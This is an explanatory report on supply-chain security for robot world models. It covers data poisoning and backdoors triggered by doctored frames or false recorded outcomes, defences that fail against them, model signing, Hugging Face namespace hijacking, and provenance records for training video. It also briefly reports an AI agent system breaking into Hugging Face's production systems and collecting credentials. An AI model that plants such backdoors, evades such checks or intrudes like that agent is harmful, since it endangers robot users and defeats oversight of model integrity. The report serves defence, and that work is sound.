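Here the seller alters a frame so that the world model's forecast stays accurate if the policy begins with the attacker's chosen action and becomes inaccurate if it begins with any other. Only the attacker's action then leads to a useful result, so the policy learns to take it whenever it sees the altered pixels, which serve as the trigger. Riaño and colleagues built a similar effect into a checkpoint's weights, but in this attack the altered frame produces it in a clean model.

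Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated this from start to finish on DINO-WM, a world model with about 500 million parameters, using a task that required steering around a wall to a goal. They altered 5 percent of the starting frames, trained policies inside the world model, and tested them in the original simulator, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. When the trigger was present, the policy kept moving down and to the right until it got stuck in a corner. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies did as well as clean ones. This is a complete backdoor in a policy, but the task was very simple and involved no physical robot.

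For larger models, the evidence covers only the world model's predictions, because the researchers did not train a policy on them. They altered frames from DROID, the robot-arm dataset, and gave them to an action-conditioned version of Cosmos-Predict2.5. As intended, its predictions were closest to normal when the arm took the attacker's action and got worse as the action moved away from it.

Another model, R2-Dreamer, was much harder to attack. It predicted a believable future even from an image of pure noise, so the researchers could not attack it just by making its forecasts implausible. They had to steer it towards futures that its own scoring component rated badly, and to doctor 25 percent of the starting frames. On the Reacher task, the average distance between the policy's action and the attacker's then fell from 1.41 to 0.51, with no loss of normal performance. A buyer might notice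 that many doctored frames, so the choice of world model could matter a great deal.

### What the seller needs to know

The seller needs the world model's weights to work out which pixels to change. It is reasonable to assume the seller has them for Cosmos, whose weights are public. But the researchers tuned their doctored frames to the same model that later processed them, whereas a robot maker might fine-tune Cosmos first and keep the result private. The seller could try to imitate that private version by fine-tuning Cosmos on the recordings it is about to sell. How well frames tuned to the imitation would work on the private version is an open question.

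The seller also has to guess how the buyer will use the recordings. If the buyer trains on them directly or picks a different world model, the attack may have no effect. The instruction is easier to guess, since sellers usually describe the task in each recording. *BadWorld* (2026) presents a method for altering one image so that a world model's predictions go wrong whatever actions the user later chooses, so the attacker doesn't have to guess those actions. The attacker still needs the model, but the alteration is too faint to see. Rathbun and colleagues allowed fairly large colour changes, and expect later attacks to be harder to notice.

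A related attack on ordinary physics simulators needs no knowledge of the buyer's system. A simulated mug has a visible shape and a simpler, invisible one that the simulator uses to calculate contact. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) altered only the invisible shape, so a robot learned to grip a mug that did not match the real one. Policies trained to pick up objects succeeded about 89 percent of the time in the poisoned simulator. On a physical robot, the attack reduced success by an average of 62 percentage points across three objects.

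These simulators calculate physics from rules instead of learning it from video, so the result doesn't establish that a seller could attack Cosmos without access to the model. It does show on real hardware how a fault can stay hidden when a developer trains and tests a robot in the same inaccurate simulation.

### False outcomes in fine-tuning data

An attacker can also use a robot maker's data to change the world model itself. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, consider a developer that regularly fine-tunes a world model on recordings from its own robots. The attacker can alter some of those records, for example by breaking into the system that stores them. Each record contains a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s′*, and fine-tuning adjusts the model *P* to reduce its total squared error:

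Σ ‖s′ − P(s, a)‖²

The attacker changes only *s′*, in up to 10 percent of 5,000 records. For example, a record of a push that moves a mug ten centimetres might be changed to show nine. To choose the false outcomes, the researchers first search for a world model that would lead a planner into bad decisions while staying close to the truth. They then adjust the records so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the developer's model towards it. This seeded bias makes the robot worse at its job in general.

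Hu and colleagues tested the attack mainly on TD-MPC2, which plans by comparing 512 possible action sequences three steps ahead. Across twelve simulated tasks, the attack reduced the robot's return by between 4 and 25 percent. The table gives results for five of these tasks. For comparison, it also includes a version of the attack that steers the model towards random errors, and another in which the attacker replaces the model with the harmful one.

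| Task | Clean data | Random errors | Chosen errors | Model replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Pen twirl | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

These losses are modest, and on the push task random errors did more damage than carefully chosen ones. The researchers had picked settings that made the poison hard to detect. With a slightly less cautious setting, the humanoid's return fell to 521, although returns varied widely between episodes.

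When the researchers added clean data, increasing the dataset from 5,000 records to 25,000 while keeping the same 500 false ones, the humanoid's return recovered from 521 to 679. That was still below the return of 739 with 250 false records in the smaller dataset, even though false records made up 5 percent of that dataset and only 2 percent of the larger one. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, but they fit the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

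The researchers tried defences at three points. Before fine-tuning, they compared each recorded outcome with a clean model's prediction and looked for differences that built up over the recording. On the push task, this caught 8 percent of poisoned recordings and wrongly flagged 6 percent of clean ones, so it was little better than guessing. It caught 40 percent when the attacker made no serious effort to hide.

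TRIM, a defence that discards the records that fit worst during fine-tuning, made performance worse. In one comparison, the humanoid's return was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the false records cause TRIM to discard genuine ones.

Monitoring the robot after fine-tuning was more promising, although by then the robot is already acting on the poisoned model. On the push task, the model's prediction error roughly doubled, from 0.080 to 0.171, which an attentive operator could notice. On humanoid walk, it rose only from 0.092 to 0.110.

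Like Rathbun and colleagues, the researchers mostly assumed that the attacker has the model's weights. They also altered latent states directly, whereas someone selling video would have to find pictures that produce the same effect. In a preliminary test without the exact weights, they used a different model to prepare the false records, and the return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on one task and from 1,290 to 1,064 on another. This is weak evidence because the spread between episodes was larger than either drop. A test on DINO-WM gave a clearer result. After the researchers poisoned 15 percent of the data, success at pushing a block into place fell from 92 to 77 percent. Neither test involved a model as large as Cosmos.

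### Checking the generated data

A better check of the incoming data could in principle find the false records, because they contain outcomes that never happened, but the robot in the doctored demonstrations really did make those safe movements. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a check for recordings whose instructions don't match the robot's movements. Removing the recordings it flagged raised a real robot's average success from 73.8 to 78.8 percent. But the check would probably pass a dishonest seller's recording in which somebody asks for the toy train and the arm picks it up. Robot makers therefore have to check the world model's output as well as the data they buy.

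Some developers already screen generated robot videos for quality. *FailureGen* (2026) uses an adapted Cosmos3-Nano to generate videos of robots failing at tasks, which an automated system and human reviewers check. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) puts 3,000 generated sequences through two automatic filters. One keeps sequences in which the robot makes good progress on its task, and the other keeps those in which the video matches the robot's actions.

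Quality filters like these could miss both attacks by Rathbun and colleagues. When a grater turns into a steak, the robot appears to complete its task, and its movements match the video because the inverse dynamics model derived them from it. In the action-conditioned attack, filtering might help the attacker. Forecasts look broken when the robot does something other than the attacker's action, so discarding them would leave mostly forecasts that show the attacker's action. Nobody has tested this, but it would resemble the way TRIM backfired.

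NVIDIA's own safety filter for Cosmos did no better, blocking none of the attacks when Rathbun and colleagues switched it on. It also let through the plain instruction "pick up the handgun". The researchers suggest developing filters that compare the instruction with the video, although a simple version was unreliable. They also suggest training world models on doctored images so that the models learn to resist them, but this could make a model less capable.

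*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* recommends checking synthetic demonstrations with provenance records, physical-consistency checks, trigger tests and tests for contamination in any model trained on the data. The survey warns against relying on how good the video looks, but it gives little detail on how to carry out these steps. It also notes that no standard test for synthetic-data contamination exists yet.

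Tracking provenance is the easiest control to put into practice. FailureGen already stores the source of each generated video. If a robot maker does the same and later finds that one seller's recordings were doctored, it can remove every video generated from those recordings and retrain.

A physical-consistency check should follow each object from the first frame to the last. It would flag a grater that becomes a steak, which a check of only the final frame would miss. World models also make such mistakes when there is no attack, so the check would reject some harmless videos, but those are poor training data anyway.

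Testing for triggers should be easier here than with a poisoned checkpoint, because the robot maker already has the trigger in the frames it purchased. It could show all the frames to the finished policy and look for a group that produces the same movement regardless of the goal. It could also generate each video twice, once from the original frame and once from a slightly blurred copy, and examine the pairs that differ most. Both ideas are untested against these attacks.

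A robot maker could test for contamination by training one policy with the generated data and another without it, then comparing them on a physical robot. The comparison has to include situations that would trigger the harmful behavior. The poisoned DINO-WM policies performed normally until the trigger appeared, and a kitchen robot that has learned to put graters in the microwave will seem normal until there is a grater on the counter.

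## Signing model files

Even if a developer releases a sound world model, someone can alter a copy of the checkpoint and upload it under a name that robot makers trust. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to the files so that users can detect the substitution.

### Altered copies and borrowed names

Many open models reach their users through Hugging Face, a hub where anyone can publish a model under a name of the form Author/ModelName. Programs often fetch a model by that name alone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security group Unit 42, showed that this is unsafe because when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again, and a stranger can register it and upload a different model to the old address.

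The switch is harder to notice after a company moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so programs keep working and nobody updates the address in them. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and those programs start downloading the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim. Google now scans for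 abandoned models daily and blocks their deployment.

Those test models did their damage through ordinary code. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens the file. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the security company JFrog, which counted 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. Safer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers, but they don't stop a backdoor in the weights, which is also stored as numbers.

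Weights like that are cheap to make. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight language model until it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. According to Digital Trends, she needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a similar method to put a backdoor into five open-weight models. Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning, like the dishonest contractor in BadVideo, so her result doesn't show how many examples an outsider would need to plant in pretraining data.

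Paxton-Fear also works for the security company Semgrep, whose *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. That lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can reliably detect such tampering.

An attacker could also target the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into the company's production systems that July and collect credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. But an intruder with the right credentials might be able to replace files under a genuine name, and users would need a way to detect the change without relying on the hub.

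### From file hashes to a signature

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If a developer publishes the hash, users can calculate the hash of their own copy and compare the two.

A hash on a web page is weak evidence that a model file is authentic, because an attacker who can edit the page can replace both the file and the hash. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, describes a public model whose file matched neither of the hashes its author had listed over time. The researchers guessed that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash, but a user could not tell this from an attack. They recommended that model hubs require digital signatures.

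Eight years later, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for model signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, adds advice on using it. The process has six steps, one of which is optional.

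1. **Hash each file.** The signing program calculates a hash, typically with the SHA-256 method, for the weights, configuration and every other file in the release. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. **Build the manifest.** The program lists every file name with its hash. It can also calculate one root hash from the list, which then identifies the whole model in other documents.
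3. **Sign the manifest.** The developer's private key produces a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
4. **Bind the key to an identity.** A company can use a certificate that connects the key to its name. Alternatively, the open-source service Sigstore lets a developer log in with an existing account and issues a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-lived key to steal.
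5. **Record the signature in a public log.** This step is optional in OMS, but Sigstore's public service does it automatically. A company can then watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.
6. **Verify.** The user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. CoSAI recommends doing this right after download and again just before loading the model.

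For files numbered 1 to *n*, the first three steps are:

hᵢ = SHA-256(fileᵢ)

M = [(name₁, h₁), …, (nameₙ, hₙ)]

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The user should accept the model only if σ is a valid signature on M by the expected signer and every downloaded file matches its hash in M.

### One changed file

Suppose a robot maker downloads a world model with four files, and an attacker has altered the second weight file so that a red sticker triggers a backdoor. The hashes below are invented, and they are shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

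| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 41c7…e2 | 41c7…e2 | Match |
| Weights, part 1 | 9a03…5f | 9a03…5f | Match |
| Weights, part 2 | d86b…17 | 2e94…c0 | Mismatch |
| Video encoder | 70fe…a8 | 70fe…a8 | Match |

Verification fails if even one file does not match. The result shows which file changed but not what the change does, so it does not distinguish a damaged download from a backdoor.

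The attacker could try to fix the mismatch by writing 2e94…c0 into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing the new manifest with another key would produce a valid signature from the wrong person, so the user has to specify whose signature to expect. For example, the command in IBM's *Signature verification* includes the address that IBM uses to sign its Granite models, and should reject a signature from anyone else.

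A simpler attack is to delete the signature, which works unless the robot maker refuses unsigned models. Another is to offer an old release with a fault that the developer has since fixed. The old signature is still genuine, so the robot maker also has to check that it has the version it wanted.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. To check a model, a user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs one command, which fails if anything doesn't match. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental.

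Google's security team has worked with Kaggle, its hub for data and models, on a model-signing prototype that needs no extra effort from developers. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploading account's identity, and then shows whether the signature is valid.

Hugging Face has long allowed developers to sign individual changes to a model's files, but few did. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that the site also didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on Hugging Face's label that a signature was valid. These figures predate OMS, and nobody seems to have published a count of OMS signatures on any hub.

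It is unclear which world models are signed. NVIDIA's policy should cover any Cosmos checkpoint in NGC, but its announcement doesn't mention Cosmos, and its worked example is a model for dashboard cameras. There appear to be no public instructions for verifying a signature on Cosmos or V-JEPA 2 files from Hugging Face. A robot maker can look for NGC's "Signed" label on the exact version it plans to use. If the model is on several hubs, that label is a good reason to download it from NGC.

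Even without a signature, users can follow Saraf and Balassiano's recommendations to request a specific recorded version of a model, rather than whatever its name currently points to, and to keep a vetted copy on their company's own storage. Both steps protect against the model being replaced later, including under a re-registered name, but neither is evidence that the first download was genuine.

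A signature is also useless if nobody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how server clusters load models, notes that NVIDIA signs its catalogue but that checking signatures on download remains a manual task. Red Hat distributes a tool that verifies a model automatically before a cluster starts it. A fleet of robots that receives new weights overnight would need similar automatic verification, because nobody would be there to run the check.

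### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular signer approved these exact files, but the signer may not have made them. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model in NGC is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. A user who wants proof that Meta produced the weights would need a signature from Meta. The same applies to the Alibaba video encoder in Cosmos 3. If the encoder had contained a backdoor when NVIDIA received it, NVIDIA's signature on the files would still be valid.

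Signing also doesn't detect poisoned training data. If planted clips put a fault into a world model before its developer signed it, every hash matches and verification succeeds. Google (2025) says its guarantee for signed models holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, and CoSAI says signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

NVIDIA signs model files just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. If an insider altered the weights during packaging, NVIDIA would sign the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that investigators can work out when the files changed.

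Signing would expose a copy like Paxton-Fear's to a user who wanted the original, because verification would fail. It would not protect a user who deliberately chose her version, perhaps because it was described as producing better code, since that version would carry her own valid signature. Many people pick fine-tuned models from developers they have never heard of, so a verified name gives them little reason to trust a model.

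A signature is also less trustworthy if someone else can take over the signer's account name. Kaggle's prototype signs with the uploader's identity on the hub. If a hub adopted that design and let strangers register abandoned names, as Hugging Face did in the Unit 42 research, an attacker might obtain valid signatures under the old name. This risk is an inference from the two designs, and nobody has reported such an attack. The hub could prevent it by retiring deleted names or by tying signatures to an account number that it never reuses.

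Some developers sign only the weights, which leaves other files open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and configuration files around a language model, and notes that signing and verifying the whole release would prevent it. A robot policy's configuration may include the scale that converts the network's outputs into joint angles. Changing that number could make an arm swing too far, even if the weights are unchanged. OMS can cover all of these files, but it protects only those the developer includes.

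Signing does not completely eliminate the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, although CoSAI claims it does. In NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same service as the model and the signature, so an intruder who controlled that service could try to replace all three. Users can reduce this risk by keeping a certificate they obtained earlier and investigating any change, but probably few do.

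Security writers disagree about how much signing can contribute. Semgrep argues that because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights, users need independent auditors and records of where models came from. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the real problem is integrity, and that the remedy is attested origins, reproducible training and evidence of tampering. Signing supplies the evidence of tampering. Reproducible training is unrealistic for a large world model because outsiders lack both the chips and the video to repeat it. For Cosmos, Semgrep's proposal of independent auditors is more practical, if NVIDIA lets them see the data.

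### Fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions

A robot maker rarely runs a world model as the developer released it. It may fine-tune the model, merge it with another by combining their weights, or quantise it, which means storing the weights less precisely so the model fits on a smaller chip. Each of these steps changes the model's hashes, so the developer's signature no longer verifies, whether the change was legitimate or malicious.

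If the robot maker keeps the video encoder frozen and stores it in a separate file, that file's hash should still match the one in the original manifest. The rest of the model needs a new signature, and CoSAI recommends that whoever makes a change signs the result. Even a small adjustment can require hashing everything again, which *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies as a weakness of current methods.

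The new signature shows who adapted the model but doesn't link the adapted model to the original. A build attestation, a signed statement about how someone produced a file, can provide that link. The in-toto framework gives these statements a standard form, with a subject, a type and the claim itself, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). SLSA, a set of security levels for software, uses that form to record how a build happened. OMS signatures already contain an in-toto statement, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, so similar tools can handle both signatures and attestations.

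For a warehouse robot built on Cosmos, an attestation might contain the following:

| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Root hash of the fine-tuned model |
| Type | Build provenance |
| Inputs | Root hash of the Cosmos checkpoint, hash of the fine-tuning dataset |
| Process | Version of the training program and its settings |
| Signer | The robot maker |

A customer could check NVIDIA's signature on the original checkpoint, then the robot maker's statement that its own model came from that checkpoint. If someone later found a backdoor in the original, the customer could search its records for every model with the original's root hash among its inputs, which would make a recall much faster.

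The statement still depends on the robot maker's honesty. A dishonest company could name the genuine Cosmos checkpoint but start from a poisoned copy. SLSA's higher levels make this harder by requiring isolated builds and review by two people. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that they don't cover how a file gets from the build to the user. Similarly, Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which hub delivered it.

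The best way to check such a claim is to repeat the step and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether outsiders can do this for quantised language models. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. None recorded everything an outsider would need. All of them omitted the build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor, because the format has no field for it. Small differences in rounding between environments can change the final file.

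Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four repositories that had disclosed their other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details (a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of some models), seven of eight files matched exactly on one common family of processors and five of eight on another. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 percent.

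An exact match matters because an attacker can hide tampering in small differences. When the researchers allowed for normal rounding variation, their statistical test could detect random tampering once it affected more than about 0.2 percent of the weights, but it missed a targeted edit. Repeating the quantisation also fails against an attacker who designs the original weights so that the harm appears only after honest quantisation, because the recreated file would match the harmful one exactly.

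Nobody appears to have repeated this study for world models, although quantised ones would clearly be useful on robots with small onboard computers. Merging should be similarly easy to check, because it is mostly arithmetic on the source weights. Fine-tuning is harder to check. Training involves random choices, and rounding differences build up over many steps, so an honest repeat will often produce slightly different weights. The repeat would also require the robot maker's dataset, which the company may not want to share. A customer will usually have to trust the robot maker's account of the training and the data.

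## Recording where training video came from

Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it. People who copy and repackage datasets often leave out the documentation, so a robot maker can describe its training data honestly without knowing where the clips came from. If a developer with good provenance records learns of one poisoned clip, it can work out which other clips to suspect, which models were trained on them and whom to warn.

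### What public datasets record

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced 3,916 public datasets by hand for *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The 104 video datasets among them date from 2009 to 2024 and contain 1.13 million hours of footage. For each dataset, the researchers followed code repositories, websites and papers back to the original sources, then recorded the dataset's licence, the organisation that made it and the sources' own terms.

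YouTube supplied 71 percent of the video. For 36 percent of the video datasets, the researchers found no licence or statement of intended use. The licences they did find could leave out restrictions set by the video's sources. Only about a third of the hours had a dataset licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99 percent of the hours came from datasets with at least one source that restricts commercial use.

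These findings mostly concern legal rights, and a properly licensed dataset can still contain 250 poisoned clips. A developer who knows only that a clip came from YouTube doesn't know who uploaded it, when it was collected or whether the file has changed since. The loss of documentation during repackaging matters more for security, because once someone merges a bad dataset into a larger one without recording it, it is hard to find everywhere the data went.

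The audit ends in 2024, and developers have since trained world models on much larger private collections. Its 104 datasets together contain about as much footage as Meta used for V-JEPA 2, and less than 6 percent of the 20 million hours NVIDIA gathered for the first Cosmos. NVIDIA has disclosed little about where the Cosmos video came from, so the audit probably covers the better-documented part of all training video. Developers also increasingly need to record which clips are synthetic. VidProM, a 2024 dataset in the audit, alone contains nearly 7 million generated videos.

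### Three kinds of record

Content Credentials are signed records attached to individual photographs, videos and other files. The industry coalition C2PA (2026) publishes the standard for them. A compatible camera writes statements about, for example, the device and the location, adds a hash of the footage and signs the result. If an editor later shortens the video in a compatible program, the program can add a record of the edit and list the original as an "ingredient". A viewer's software can then check the signatures and show the history.

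Developers can also make one signed manifest for a whole batch of clips, including clips that arrived without credentials. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a list of every file's location and hash, and a higher-level manifest can combine several such lists. The guidance suggests recording how the developer divided the data and the order in which the model trained on it, because an attacker can poison a model by changing the order without altering any clip.

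An AI bill of materials describes a whole model or system. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025) extends companies' existing software inventories to include information such as data collection methods. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends listing each dataset's sources, selection criteria, acquisition methods and preprocessing. A bill can also link models to each other. An example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* links a text-to-speech model to its training dataset and to the earlier model its makers started from.

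| Record | Covers | Stores | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | One video | Device, edits, earlier versions, hash | The signer, such as a camera maker or publisher |
| Signed dataset manifest | A batch of clips | Location and hash of each clip | Whoever assembled the batch |
| AI bill of materials | A model or system | Descriptions of datasets, base models, software and licences | Whoever wrote the bill |

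The bill of materials is the easiest of these to produce, but it is the least useful for finding one bad clip because a single entry may cover 100 million clips. The conformance rules in SPDX's *Dataset* profile require two statements about each dataset's licence and none about its origin, so a developer could omit the origin and still conform. A bill is much more useful if its dataset entry points to a signed manifest that lists the clips.

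For world models, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* recommends provenance records for captions and generated sequences as well as for the original video. If NVIDIA recorded which version of its captioning model described each clip, it could find the clips affected by a version that later turned out to be faulty and caption them again.

### Warning people who build on a faulty model

Software developers can run a command that checks whether any package their program depends on has a known security hole. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for AI in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*. Each model would have a machine-readable record that names the models and datasets it came from. The records would form a graph, so when somebody reports a fault in one model, software could follow the links and warn the owners of every model built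 on it.

The researchers showed why this would help by tracing the links by hand. They started with PLIP, a model for reading pathology images. Its makers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, the web image collection in which a Stanford team later found child sexual abuse material. PLIP's makers hadn't filtered rigorously for such material, so some of it may have been in their training data. The researchers identified four published medical models that relied on PLIP. The search took more than 60 hours, including at least two hours for each downstream model, because the information was scattered across papers and reports in different formats.

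Under this proposal, a company can keep private records and merge them with the public ones. A carmaker could therefore receive a warning about a public Cosmos checkpoint without revealing that its cars use it. But the public collection had only about 50 records when the paper came out, and Hugging Face hosts more than a million models. The system would help most if hubs created a record automatically with each upload, which the researchers hope Hugging Face and Kaggle will do.

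Some developers will leave out the model they started from, by mistake or on purpose. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to infer it by comparing a model's behaviour with that of possible ancestors. The method is designed to return the smallest set of candidates that contains all the true ancestors with high probability. It can find an ancestor only if the investigator includes it among the candidates. The research concerns language models, so the method's accuracy on world models is unknown.

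### Fingerprinting 100 million clips

Keeping a record of every clip sounds expensive, but the storage is trivial. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so for the roughly 100 million clips used to pretrain the first Cosmos:

100,000,000 × 32 bytes = 3.2 GB

That would fit on a cheap memory stick. The 347.7 million clips for Cosmos 3 would need about 11 GB.

A developer can also prove that one clip belongs to the collection without revealing the others. It arranges the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 100 million hashes into 50 million:

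parent = SHA-256(left hash, right hash)

It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The resulting hash tree has 27 levels of pairing because 2²⁷ (about 134 million) is the first power of two above 100 million.

To check whether a clip is in the collection, an auditor needs the developer to supply the hash paired with the clip's own hash, then the hash paired with their parent, and so on up the tree. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the published root. This takes about 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Changing any clip would change the root, so a developer that publishes its root on release day can't quietly edit the list afterwards.

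Proving that a clip is absent is harder. A developer could sort the hashes and show the two adjacent hashes that the clip's hash would fall between, but someone would have to check that the whole list was sorted.

Hashes match only exact copies. A developer cuts long videos into clips, so the hash of a full video that an outsider downloads from YouTube won't match the hash of any clip. An attacker can also upload hundreds of slightly different versions of the same doctored scene, each with its own hash. A useful register therefore also needs the original video's ID, the uploader's account, the collection date and the software that processed the clip. At a generous 500 bytes per clip, these fields add 50 GB for 100 million clips.

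### From one poisoned clip to the robots

Suppose a developer keeps such a register and has divided its 100 million clips into 10,000 collection batches. A security researcher then reports an account that uploaded doctored videos in which cartons with a certain logo never topple.

1. The developer searches the register for the account and finds 250 clips in 40 batches.
2. It quarantines the clips, then examines similar videos from other accounts in case the attacker used several.
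3. It looks up the checkpoints trained on those batches. This is possible if each checkpoint's record names its training data and the checkpoint before it, as C2PA recommends.
4. It searches model records for everything built on those checkpoints and warns the owners.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of research on world-model safety, for provenance records that connect each item of training data to its source, the conditions of its collection, its processing and the versions of the dataset and model that used it. They acknowledge that these records don't prevent an attack, but say they let a developer trace suspicious behaviour, remove the data responsible and return to an earlier version of the model. The survey offers this as engineering advice and reports no experiment in which a developer used such records to trace and remove poison from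 a world model.

Returning to an earlier version may be much less useful for pretraining than it sounds. If the developer shuffles all 100 million clips before training, the 250 poisoned ones are spread throughout. The chance that a checkpoint saved after only 1 percent of training has seen none of them is:

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Almost every later checkpoint will have been trained on some of the poisoned clips, so a thorough rollback means starting again, which for the first Cosmos would occupy 10,000 chips for another three months. Rollback is far more practical when the clips were added late in training. If they were only in a fine-tuning set, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without them.

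Even when retraining is too expensive, the clips the developer finds through the register can reveal the trigger, which users of a backdoored model normally don't know. Users can then film cartons with that logo toppling and add the clips to their fine-tuning data, although nobody has tested this repair on a backdoored world model.

The warning also has to reach people who no longer use the world model. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiment on DINO-WM, the lasting damage was in the policy, so replacing the world model would not have repaired it. *Towards Safe World Models* makes this point about recovery and recommends asking which parameters learned from the contaminated data. A robot maker would therefore need to record which generated videos it used to train each policy.

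Provenance can sometimes expose an attack directly. The false outcomes that Hu and colleagues put into robot recordings were hard to spot from their content. But if each robot had signed a hash of its recording at the time it was made, a recording changed later in the storage system would no longer have matched its hash. The survey similarly recommends keeping an append-only history of new recordings and holding them in an isolated store until the developer has checked them. These measures wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the robot itself.

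### Where the records run out

Most web video loses its credentials before a developer can collect it. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms. None kept the credentials, and only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial.

Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source* explains that platforms build a new file from each upload and the original metadata doesn't carry over, so they can lose this information without deliberately removing it. The new file also has a different hash, so a saved copy of the old credentials would no longer match it. As a partial remedy, C2PA lets software use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to look up the original record in a database. This works only if somebody has stored the record there,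 and a fingerprint that tolerates small changes is weaker evidence than an exact hash.

Developers also can't rely on the platforms' labels to exclude generated video. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. YouTube labelled roughly half of the material posted there and TikTok about a third. A developer that collected from YouTube and discarded everything labelled as AI-generated might still keep a large share of the generated clips.

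Older video leaves an even bigger gap, because footage filmed before cameras supported Content Credentials has none, and anyone who adds them today can vouch only for the file as it is now. A developer that accepted only video with an unbroken history from camera to download would have to discard nearly all video on the web. For video without that history, the developer can record the web address, date and hash when it collects each file. This record would show whether anyone changed a clip after collection, but not whether an attacker doctored it before uploading it.

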